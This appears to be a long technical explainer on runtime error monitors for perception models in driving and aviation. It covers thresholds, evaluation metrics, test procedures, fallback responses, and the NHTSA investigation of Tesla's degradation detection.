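Suppose an activation monitor and a lidar comparison produce independent signals. The activation monitor detects 80% of errors and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, while the lidar comparison detects 60% and has a false-alarm rate of 2%. If an alarm from either one is enough, the combined monitor detects 92% of errors, with a false-alarm rate of 6.9%. Requiring both lowers the detection rate to 48% and the false-alarm rate to 0.1%.

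The costs can settle which is better. With 2% of frames wrong, each combination of signals implies a probability of error:

| Activation monitor | Lidar comparison | Probability that the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Suspicious | 91% |
| Suspicious | Normal | 12% |
| Normal | Suspicious | 11% |
| Normal | Normal | 0.2% |

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm when the probability of an error exceeds about 5%, so either signal is enough. If a miss is only five times as bad, the threshold is 17%, and the monitor should raise an alarm only when both signals are present.

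When there are more signals, or when the signals are scores instead of yes/no answers, engineers can use labelled errors to fit a small model that weighs them. This also handles signals that overlap, such as two distances computed from the same layer, which a simple calculation would count as separate evidence. But more signals do not always help. In Gogulapati's test, the softmax score combined with entropy and a distance was worse at ranking errors than the softmax score alone.

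There is also a theoretical reason not to rely only on the detector's confidence. *Removable Defects* cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues that, for models restricted to a limited class of functions, the best rule for rejecting outputs is a separate function rather than a threshold on the model's own confidence.

### After a model update

A threshold applies to only one version of the detector. Retraining changes the activations, so a score that was rare before may become common. If the scores of correct frames follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1.645 gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If an update shifts the mean to 0.5, the rate at the same threshold rises to 12.6%, or about 4,400 false alarms an hour.

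Engineers can restore the false-alarm rate by running the new version on held-out images and choosing a new threshold from the monitor's scores on frames that version gets right. That does not restore the detection rate, which they can check only with fresh examples of the new version's errors.

Improving the detector can also make the alarms less useful. If the new version halves the error rate to 1%, the share of correct alarms at the middle threshold falls from 25% to 14%, even though the monitor is as good as before.

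In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025) propose tuning monitors on artificially altered inputs before release, logging their verdicts in operation, and recalibrating the monitors at set intervals. They did not test this in an experiment, but the logs can still show that an alarm rule no longer fits.

### Signs of a badly set rule

The simplest figure to watch is the share of frames that raise an alarm. In their study of polyp detection and other tasks, Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues used a standard correction to estimate how often distribution shifts occur from how often a detector reports them. The same formula works for errors:

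share of wrong frames = (alarm share − false-alarm rate)/(detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the running example, 6.5% of frames raise an alarm, so the formula gives (6.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 2%. If the alarm share dropped to 3%, the result would be negative, which is impossible, so at least one of the assumed rates must be wrong. If the alarm share rose to 20%, the result would also be 20%, and either the detector would be failing badly or the false-alarm rate would have risen. Engineers would have to label a sample of the logged frames to find out which.

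The estimate needs enough frames to be reliable. Over ten seconds, chance moves it by about 3 percentage points in either direction, even if frames are independent, compared with less than 0.2 points over an hour. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues therefore recommend short windows for a system that must stop immediately when the risk is too high, and long windows for judging whether a system is worth using.

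When an alarm switches on and off several times a second, the score is usually hovering around the threshold. Ending the alarm only when the score falls below a lower threshold prevents the car from repeatedly braking and releasing the brakes.

A lack of alarms can also indicate a problem. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new data, because the monitors were too weak or the responses too costly for any alarm to be worthwhile. In another comparison, a rule that stopped the robot at step 168 without using any signal had a lower cost than a monitor that tracked the robot's progress. If such a rule does as well as the monitor, changing the threshold is unlikely to be enough.

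Vardal and colleagues warn that people may ignore or switch off a monitor that raises many false alarms, and its detection rate is then zero.

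## Testing whether the monitor catches real errors

Engineers measure a monitor's detection and false-alarm rates by running it on labelled data. In many published tests, the labels mark whether each input is familiar, not whether the model got it right. A monitor can do very well on such a test and still miss most of the model's errors.

### Why unfamiliar inputs are the wrong standard

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that testers should score monitors by how well they detect the model's errors. Their first reason is that there is no exact boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When they brightened a set of photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Any line a tester draws between familiar and unfamiliar images here is arbitrary, but the tester can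 check objectively whether the classifier got each image right.

Their other reason is that the two standards give different results even when the line between familiar and unfamiliar images is clear. To show this, they simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. They ran 54 scenarios, combining each of three image collections with nine unfamiliar sets and two classifiers. Some unfamiliar sets contained new classes, some contained blurred, brightened or coarsened images, and others contained images altered to fool the classifier.

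When images come from new classes, every answer the classifier gives is wrong, so the perfect detector should do best there. It missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images. It missed more of the errors on the altered and manipulated images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

The figure of 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. Suppose a test contains 10,000 familiar images, of which the model gets 200 wrong, and 10,000 images of new classes, all of which it gets wrong. The perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of the 10,200 errors, or 98%. If the test instead has only 100 images of new classes, which is closer to ordinary driving, the same detector catches 100 of 300 errors, or 33%.

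Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the two standards ranked them differently. The interval-box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at recognising unfamiliar images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its novelty score could therefore pick one that misses more errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set alarm thresholds, adopted the error standard for similar reasons. It adds that even the training set usually contains images the model gets wrong.

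### Do the methods detect unfamiliar inputs at all?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* accepts that recognising unfamiliar inputs can be a worthwhile goal, but argues that the usual methods don't measure whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. A confidence score measures the model's uncertainty about which of its known classes to choose, and a distance in the hidden layers measures whether the activations are unusual. A classifier that has only learned to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence, because its training didn't require it to learn what sets animals apart from aircraft.

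The paper tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images. The common remedies did not solve the problem. Adding a class for "anything else", for instance, worked only for objects similar to that class's training examples. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines learned this extra class from cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice.

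Part of this criticism matters less for an error monitor. The paper found high uncertainty on photographs that show several objects, and counts this against the methods because the photographs are familiar. But a classifier that must give one answer for such a photograph may well give the wrong one, so an alarm could be justified. The aeroplane is a problem by either standard, because the classifier is confident and wrong.

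The paper also advises engineers to decide whether a model should work under changed conditions or flag them. For a car, detecting pedestrians in drizzle is more useful than reliably reporting the drizzle. The two aims can conflict, as when training a classifier to give low confidence on unusual images lowered its accuracy on altered but recognisable ones by more than 10%.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs as a precaution

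Dario and colleagues offer a reasonable reply to both papers. They defend rejecting unfamiliar inputs as a precaution, even when the model may be handling them well. An engineer who has never tested the detector in a sandstorm has no evidence that it works there, and a few correct detections would not change that. Dario and colleagues add that severe disturbances are rare, so rejecting most of the affected images is acceptable.

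This is a good argument for a rule about when to use the model, provided that the condition is rare and the fallback response is safe. It does not show that the monitor catches errors, and it has little bearing on the errors the model makes in clear daylight. It also does not require a separate standard for testing. Engineers can adopt the precaution and still count every correct output it rejects as a false alarm, so that they know how much usable output they lose.

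### When the labels are wrong

Scoring a monitor on real errors requires reliable ground truth, which object-detection datasets often lack. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (2026) found that up to 13% of the objects in widely used test sets of supposedly unfamiliar objects belong to classes the detector knows. Tests on such sets penalize a monitor for accepting a correctly detected car. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that a detector may also miss an unfamiliar object altogether. A test that scores only the reported boxes cannot count these misses, so the paper's benchmark also measures whether the detector finds the unknown objects.

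Ordinary test sets have a different problem, which is that their labels leave out some objects. Penquitt and colleagues found such omissions when they had KITTI and three other datasets relabelled. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), relabelling 97 KITTI images raised the number of labelled boxes from 566 to 955. Nearly all the added boxes were cars, mostly hidden, distant or cut off by the edge of the image.

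Objects missing from the annotations can make a monitor's measured detection rate far too low when real errors are rare. Suppose the detector gets 200 of 10,000 frames wrong, and the monitor catches 160 of them, or 80%. In another 300 frames, the detector correctly reports an object that the annotators overlooked, so the test counts these frames as errors. The monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it flags only 15 of them. The measured detection rate is then 175 out of 500, or 35%.

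Restricting the test to objects that matter for braking removes many of these faults. Penquitt and colleagues found 22,710 missing labels in KITTI among all objects, but only 961 among objects that were at least 40 pixels in size and that the new annotators were confident about. Badly placed boxes remained more common, at 2,174.

*From Label Error Detection to Correction* found that at least 18% of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best automatic label checks missed up to 66% of these faults, so people still have to check labels by hand. The paper's most careful manual procedure took about two minutes of annotators' time per box, which is too slow for a million frames but practical for the few hundred in which the test records an error. Engineers should check those frames first, along with the frames in which the monitor raised an alarm. Neither group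 contains a pedestrian whom the annotator, the detector and the monitor all missed, so engineers should also recheck a random sample of the remaining frames.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures that cover both the benefit of a monitor and its price. If an output is simply right or wrong, each is a share of all n test outputs:

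safety gain = (wrong outputs with an alarm)/n

residual hazard = (wrong outputs without an alarm)/n

availability cost = (correct outputs with an alarm)/n

If a model is wrong on 2% of frames and its monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the safety gain is 1.6%, the residual hazard is 0.4% and the availability cost is 4.9%. The safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate. Dividing the safety gain by the error rate gives the detection rate, and dividing the availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives the false-alarm rate.

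The general definitions use the consequences of an output instead of its correctness. Let S be a score for how safe the following events are, and M a score for how well the system carries out its task. Averaged over the test cases, the measures are

safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)

residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)

availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor)

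The difference between the two versions can be large. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor checked image contrast and whether the bounding boxes were consistent from frame to frame. Any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

The monitor did well when measured frame by frame, with a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. These figures correspond to a detection rate of 76% and a false-alarm rate of about 9%. But collisions occurred in 15% of runs without the monitor, and it prevented only half of them while reducing the car's availability by 80%. A run lasted up to 220 frames, and at a false-alarm rate of 9% the first false alarm would come after about 11 frames on average if frames were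 independent. The 80% reduction depends on the car's response as well as the monitor, since a milder response would have reduced availability less.

False alarms can also reduce safety. In another experiment, Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor that rejects unsafe emergency landing sites for a drone. The monitor removed 80% of the hazard when they assessed each site separately, but about a third when they assessed where the drone finally came down, because rejecting a safe site could force the drone to open its parachute wherever it was. A false alarm that makes a car brake hard on a motorway can also be dangerous.

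*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) used the three measures to compare monitors. Residual hazard means little without the availability cost, because a monitor that rejects everything has a residual hazard of zero.

### What AUROC hides

Most papers summarise a monitor by its AUROC, which covers all possible thresholds, including many that no car could use. AUROC can therefore be a poor guide to how a monitor performs at a particular threshold. Yatbaz and colleagues tested a lidar monitor that read all three places in the network. Going from one frame to four raised its AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692, but its false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate stayed at 83%. Going from four frames to eight raised the AUROC only to 0.697, but lowered that false-alarm rate to 77%.

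Monitors with nearly the same AUROC can also have different detection rates at the same threshold, so an engineer can't work out a monitor's detection rate from its AUROC. Yatbaz and colleagues trained the best version of their monitor three times. The AUROC varied by only 0.003, which means the three monitors ranked frames almost equally well. But with the threshold fixed at 0.5, the detection rate averaged 66% and varied by about 10 percentage points.

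A high AUROC may come from a feature of the test that has nothing to do with errors. In the robot study by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, every failed attempt lasted the full 220 steps, so a long attempt was a strong sign of failure. One monitor, which counted the steps since the robot last made progress, had an AUROC of 0.979, but this fell to 0.637 once the researchers controlled for length. Crowded frames similarly inflate the scores of missed-object monitors.

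### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues' experiment is one of the most informative available because it tested three monitors on the same detector and counted errors. The detector had to find the runway in synthetic views from a landing approach, which were generated with Google Earth Studio and came from the public dataset LARD. They trained the detector, a small YOLO model, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted errors by image, using their strict overlap threshold of 0.7.

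The three monitors worked in sequence:

1. The operating-conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside the intended approach path, using its position and attitude. For example, it had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away and no more than 4 degrees to either side.
2. The input monitor computed four properties of the image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images.
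3. The internal-state monitor was an interval-box monitor on the detector's last layer, built from correct detections only. Leaving out wrong detections follows a finding by Guérin and colleagues, whose box monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75% when they did the same.

The detector got 20.2% of the ordinary test images wrong. (The paper also gives a recall of 78.1%, which would mean errors in at least 21.9% of the images, since each shows one runway. It does not explain the difference.) All figures in the table are percentages. The last column follows from the others:

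| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Internal state | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Operating conditions and internal state | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

With all three monitors, the share of images with an undetected error fell from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the monitors also rejected images that the detector had processed correctly, and these made up 31.1% of all images. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted, so an aircraft relying on those images would face an error rate only slightly below the 20.2% it would face without monitors.

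Together, the three monitors rejected 40.8% of the images and caught errors amounting to 9.7% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have caught 8.2%. The input monitor was barely better than chance, with a detection rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 19%. The internal-state monitor caught almost as many errors as the input monitor with less than half as many false alarms. Its alarms were right 38% of the time, about twice as often as random ones.

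The monitors' joint gain comes close to the sum of their separate gains. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but three independent random alarms would show the same pattern. At the detection rates measured here, independent monitors would together catch 51% of the errors, and these monitors caught 48%. Some of the correct outputs that the operating-conditions monitor rejected should count less against it, because they came from outside the approach path, where the system is not meant to rely on the detector.

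The ranking changed when Dario and colleagues degraded the same images with five kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Four of the fifteen cases show the range, again in percent of all images:

| Disturbance | Model errors | Caught by input monitor | Correct but rejected by input monitor | Caught by internal-state monitor | Correct but rejected by internal-state monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
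| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 | 67.9 | 3.9 | 11.4 |
| Heaviest noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Medium fog | 26.1 | 19.9 | 58.7 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |

Under the heaviest noise, the input monitor caught every error because it rejected every image. That is the right decision when the detector gets more than four in five images wrong, but it does not separate errors from correct outputs. Under light noise, the monitor also rejected nearly every image, although the detector still got 68% of them right. Under frosted blur, it caught only 16% of the errors and rejected 22% of the correct images, which is worse than chance. The four image properties it measures evidently change a lot under noise but only a little under this kind of blur.

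Under the heaviest noise, the internal-state monitor raised an alarm on only 6% of the images the detector got wrong (4.7 of 81.6 percentage points), but on 46% of those it got right. Dario and colleagues explain that such a monitor depends on the model and so suffers from the same disturbances. Their design suggests a more specific cause. The monitor reads only the values that belong to boxes the detector reports, and heavy noise probably left most images without any boxes, so the monitor had nothing to check and raised no alarm. A landing system could cover this case by treating an empty output as an error, because there should be a runway ahead. This would not work for a pedestrian detector, because most of its empty outputs are correct.

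Dario and colleagues conclude that an input monitor should first remove clearly abnormal images and leave finer decisions to the internal-state monitor, and that availability with the monitors is still too low for safety-critical use. Their figures support the second conclusion more firmly than the first. On ordinary images, dropping the input monitor left the error rate among accepted images unchanged and reduced the loss of availability from 31.1% to 20.3%. The input monitor's value depends on how often the aircraft encounters the disturbances that the monitor recognises.

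### How many errors get through

The number that matters for safety is the residual hazard, the share of undetected errors:

undetected errors = model's error rate × monitor's miss rate on those errors

If the model is wrong on 2% of frames and the monitor misses 20% of those errors, 0.4% of frames have an undetected error, or 144 frames an hour at 10 frames per second. In fog, the model might be wrong on 10% of frames and the monitor might miss 60% of the errors. Undetected errors would then rise to 6% of frames, or 2,160 an hour, which is 15 times as many because the model and the monitor both became worse. If fog makes up 5% of the driving, the average across all driving is 0.68%, which is far below the rate in fog.

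The number of errors in the test limits how low a miss rate engineers can claim. If a monitor missed 1% of errors, it would catch all of n independent errors with probability 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. Engineers therefore need at least 299 independent errors without a miss to claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. If the monitor misses one, they need 473.

A weaker claim can be tested with fewer errors. Catching 14 out of 14 errors is enough to show a miss rate below 20%, but a monitor with a true miss rate of 10% would pass that test only 23% of the time. With 100 errors, the engineers can allow 13 misses, and the same monitor would pass 88% of the time.

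Independent errors are hard to collect. Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 wrong frames. If the frames were independent, the engineers could claim a miss rate below about 28%. But if the frames came from five incidents, of which the monitor caught four, they could only claim a miss rate below about 66%. In the running example, each incident lasts two seconds and there are 36 per hour, so collecting 300 would take more than eight hours of labelled driving, or 300,000 frames. The engineers would need another 300 incidents for each additional condition in which they want to make the same claim.

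### A test procedure

The following procedure suits a car's pedestrian detector, and most of it carries over to other systems.

1. Split the data by place or by drive, as Dario and colleagues did with runways, to keep near-copies of the training frames out of the test. A car maker should keep all drives through the same street together.
2. Fix the detector, the monitor, the threshold and the alarm rule before looking at the test results. A threshold chosen on the test data makes the monitor look better than it is. Guérin and colleagues gave most of their monitors the threshold with the best F1 score, which is acceptable for comparing methods but not for predicting how one will perform. The false-alarm rates that Yatbaz and colleagues report for each detection rate also use thresholds read from the test results, so a threshold set beforehand would not hit those detection rates exactly.
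3. Include ordinary driving as well as real recordings of night, rain, fog and a dirty lens. Artificial disturbances can fill gaps, but the results should stand separately. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar inputs too, and scoring them by whether the model was right.
4. Recheck the labels of all recorded errors, all alarms and a random sample of the remaining frames. If there are too many alarms to check, a random sample of those will do.
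5. Run the complete alarm rule on whole sequences and count incidents as well as frames. An incident counts as caught only if the alarm comes early enough for the car to respond.
6. Report the results for each condition: the model's error rate, the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, the residual hazard and the availability cost. Add the number of independent incidents behind each figure. If fog contributed only six incidents, the report should show that instead of hiding them in an average.
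7. Compare the monitor with random alarms at the same alarm share and with a threshold on the detector's own confidence.

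## Building the monitor into the system and justifying it

A monitor that does well in these tests can still fail to protect a car if it raises an alarm too late or the car has no safe way to respond. Engineers therefore have to design the monitor together with the software around it and show that the whole system is safe enough to use.

### Before, beside or after the model

A monitor placed before the model examines the input image. It can start as soon as the camera delivers a frame, and it can keep a black or badly blurred image from reaching the model, but it has no information about how the model would respond to the image. A monitor placed beside the model reads the hidden layers while the model is still computing. A monitor placed after the model has to wait for the finished output, which it then compares with earlier frames, physical limits or another sensor.

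The delay a monitor adds depends mostly on whether the planning software waits for its result. Suppose the detector takes 80 milliseconds per frame and the check takes another 15. If the planner waits, every detection reaches it 15 milliseconds later, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 20 cm. If the planner uses detections immediately and discards them when the monitor raises an alarm, it acts on unchecked output for 15 milliseconds. This hardly matters for braking, since brakes take far longer to build up force. An air taxi's software should wait for the result before landing, because landing on a person cannot be undone.

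### Computing time and failures of the monitor itself

Monitors vary widely in how much computing time they need. The lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues needs about a millisecond per frame, while a monitor that runs a second vision model may need as much time as the detector. Average times are not enough to judge whether a monitor is fast enough. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle control loop whose worst-case execution time must stay within its limit in every test scenario. They also warn that a component can become unacceptably slow if it fetches sensor data from other systems over an external network, which is a risk for monitors that compare several sensors.

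A monitor can also slow down the detector it monitors. If the detector takes 90 milliseconds per frame and the monitor takes 15 on the same processor, the two take 105 milliseconds together. If frames arrive at 10 per second, the detector would then have to skip about one frame in 21.

If a monitor sends only alarms, a crashed monitor looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. It is safer for the monitor to send a verdict for every frame, with the frame's number, and for the car to treat a missing or outdated verdict as an alarm. This does not help if the monitor keeps reporting "no alarm" because somebody installed the wrong threshold. To catch that, the car can test the monitor at every start with a stored frame that should raise an alarm.

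Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, list design principles that large companies in a French research programme agreed on. Two of these are that the monitor must not share a dangerous failure mode with the model and must not itself endanger the system. They also recommend matching the monitor's sophistication to how critical the model's task is.

### Monitoring the past, the present and the near future

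Kaakai and Raffi observe that well-designed industrial systems have no single point of failure, so one wrong output should not cause an accident. A model that stays wrong for some time is more dangerous, because another component may fail in the meantime. A monitor that judges each output separately cannot distinguish a single wrong output from a persistent error.

In their architecture, the monitor receives the model's inputs and outputs and, through probes in the software or hardware, its internal states. A controller combines the model's output with the monitor's verdict to produce the output that the rest of the system uses. A recorder stores the data for offline analysis, which engineers can use to adjust the monitor.

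The monitor works on three timescales. Suppose a model's output should follow a straight line and stay within a narrow band around it. A present-time check raises an alarm when the output leaves the band. A near-past check compares the output over several recent cycles and can detect that it has begun to oscillate, even if it is still inside the band. A near-future check extends the current trend and raises an alarm when the output is about to leave the band.

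With three timescales and three places to look, there are nine possible checks. For a pedestrian detector they might be:

| | Near past | Present | Near future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Images have become steadily blurrier | The image is too dark | Brightness is falling towards the limit |
| Internal state | Activations have drifted for 20 frames | Activations resemble those of known misses | Activations resemble those that preceded known misses |
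| Output | A pedestrian's box flickers | A box implies a person 4 m tall | A tracked pedestrian's score is sinking towards the reporting threshold |

Kaakai and Raffi tested only present-time checks of the input. The model classified photographs of welds on car axles at a Renault plant, and the monitor checked for images that were too dark, too bright or blurred. An independent French testing institute ran it on 11,000 images. The monitor detected 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded images, depending on the type of disturbance, but only 68% to 79% of its alarms were for such images. The scoring ignored whether the model had misjudged the weld, so the test gives no detection rate for the model's errors. Combining timescales is sensible, but these results do not show how much the other eight checks would add.

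### A flight-tested monitor for an air taxi

*Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete system, which the German Aerospace Center tested in flight. An air taxi must not land while people are on the landing site, so the system uses a downward-facing camera to detect people with a small YOLO detector, which processes up to 15 frames per second.

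Two monitors run alongside the detector. The first checks that the aircraft is within the detector's operational design domain, which includes a height of 20 to 50 m, a speed of up to 10 m/s and a camera tilt of no more than 10 degrees. It also checks that the aircraft is inside a mapped area, because the detector has learned to find people against the plain background of an airfield. The second monitor measures the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and compares them with fixed limits and with the training images. Dario and colleagues later used the same four properties for their runway detector. A software switch treats the detector's boxes as trustworthy only if both monitors' checks pass.

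The team flew a six-rotor drone in place of an air taxi, with mannequins in place of people. They recorded 6,993 images over twelve flights in October 2022 and labelled 587 of them by hand. The detector found 51% of the mannequins in this sample, and 74% of its detections were correct. Among the images taken within the operational design domain, it found 87% of the mannequins, and 96% of its detections were correct.

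The improvement depends heavily on how the team planned the flights. In six of the twelve, the team deliberately broke at least one limit, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. An air taxi that normally stays within its limits would gain much less from the monitor. Even within the limits, the detector missed 13% of the mannequins. Neither monitor can detect such misses directly, because neither reads the detector's outputs or internal states.

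For the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a faulty camera. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, but the blurred images had an edge value of at most 0.01 and all the others had at least 0.1, so a simple threshold on edges would have separated them perfectly. However, this was only one kind of blur, and a severe one. In the runway study, a monitor with the same four properties did worse than chance under medium frosted blur.

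The team calculated the detection figures afterwards from recorded images, and the monitors were not connected to the autopilot. The design uses a pilot as the fallback. A warning light comes on when the monitors reject an image, and a counter shows how many images they have rejected in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera image and can look for people directly.

The monitor needed flight data that only an unstable version of the flight-control software could supply, and a crash of that software could have brought the drone down. To keep the monitor from endangering the drone, the team installed two flight controllers, one to fly the drone and one to supply the monitor's data. The monitor and the detector still ran on the same onboard computer, although the team acknowledges that certification guidelines call for independent hardware.

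### Matching the response to the available time

The right fallback response depends on how quickly the danger can develop. The times below are illustrative and apply to a car at 50 km/h:

| Response | Time it takes | Distance travelled meanwhile | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last estimate | None, but it is only credible for about 0.3 s | 4 m | The box of a tracked pedestrian disappears briefly |
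| Switch to another sensor | 0.1 s if the sensor is already running | 1.4 m | Sun glare blinds the camera |
| Slow to 30 km/h | 1.9 s at 3 m/s² | 21 m | Fog begins to hide the far end of the street |
| Stop | 2.3 s at 6 m/s² | 16 m | The monitor suspects a missed pedestrian in the car's path |
| Hand over to a person | 10 s | 139 m | Daylight is fading |

Holding the last estimate bridges a gap in a track, but it doesn't help with a pedestrian the detector has never found. The estimate also goes out of date quickly. Someone walking at 1.5 m/s moves less than half a metre in 0.3 seconds but 3 m in two seconds, which is enough to step from the pavement into the car's path.

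Slowing down makes the later responses easier. At 30 km/h the car needs about 6 m to stop instead of 16 m, so when the monitor detects only weak signs of an error, the car can slow down slightly to gain time for a clearer result. An air taxi can do even better by hovering above the landing site while the detector processes the scene several more times.

Handing control to the person is the slowest response, and the car needs another way to stay safe until the person has taken over. Handover therefore suits conditions that worsen over minutes but is too slow for a missed pedestrian.

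Engineers also have to decide when the system may use the detector again after an alarm. Torens and colleagues point out that if a single alarm disables the detector for the rest of the flight, a detector that often leaves its design domain will rarely be available. If the system switches back as soon as the alarm ends, it may alternate rapidly between the detector and the fallback. They recommend reducing the system's functions gradually and warning the pilot before the limit is reached.

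False alarms can use up the fallback too. An air taxi that wrongly detects a person at its landing site can fly to another, but this stops working if the same error occurs at several sites at once, which an attacker might try to cause.

### Correcting the estimate instead of stopping

A car may be able to continue safely by assuming the worst case consistent with its detector's output. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) tried this on a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane. The perception software estimates the distance to the car ahead and to the centre of the lane, and the angle to the lane.

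A network trained before the drive on 5,000 pairs of true and estimated values, collected in varied weather, takes an estimate and returns a set of true states that could have produced it. During the drive, the software considers only the states in this set from which the car can still stay safe. It picks the riskiest of these, meaning the one closest to a collision or to leaving the lane, and passes it to the controller as if it were the measurement. If the perception software reports a gap of 30 m and the true gap could be anything from 18 to 33 m, the controller acts as if the gap were 18 m. In clear weather the set might run from 29 to 31 m, and the correction would be small.

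Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the car safe, provided the set always contains the true state and any control action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. They tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. Without correction, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 combinations with rain or fog and in no others. Correction kept it safe in 33 of those 45. On average, the corrected drives took 2.8% longer than drives with perfect perception.

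The other 12 failed because the set did not always contain the true state. The proof assumes that it does, but on data from outside the training set this held in only 91.2% of cases. The correction rescued all 15 unsafe combinations with one steering method but only 6 of 15 with another, so a car maker would have to test it again after changing the steering software, even if the perception model stayed the same.

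The method is promising for errors in a measured quantity, such as a distance, but it would be hard to apply to missed pedestrians. An empty list of detections could mean either that the road is empty or that the detector has missed somebody. If the car always assumed the riskier case, it would brake whenever it detected nobody.

### The investigation of Tesla's degradation detection

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD, relies on a monitor and a human fallback on public roads. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone, it added a degradation detection system that is supposed to recognise when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver.

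In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, opened preliminary evaluation PE24031. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian.

By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes, still with one death, according to NHTSA's closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records revealed further crashes in similar conditions, with a missing or late alert. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driver was the fallback,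 and an alert just before impact leaves a driver no time to respond.

Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it.

NHTSA then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. In *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document that opened this stage, NHTSA expresses concern about both the original and updated systems and adds six recent incidents for review.

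NHTSA's public documents do not show which signals the system reads. The agency asked Tesla about this in July 2026, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01*. It also requested the alarm thresholds, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the delays between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. Anyone building a monitor should be able to answer the same questions. NHTSA also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and about an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to how well Tesla understood the limits of relying on cameras alone.

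Tesla's position is only partly public. On an earnings call in April 2025, the company said that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates the degradation glare causes. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, has written that FSD "can operate in all conditions". But NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla's answer to one set of follow-up questions is entirely confidential.

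NHTSA wrote in March 2026 that it was upgrading the case to evaluate the matter further, which is not a finding of a defect. In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash in October 2026, describes the investigation as still under way.

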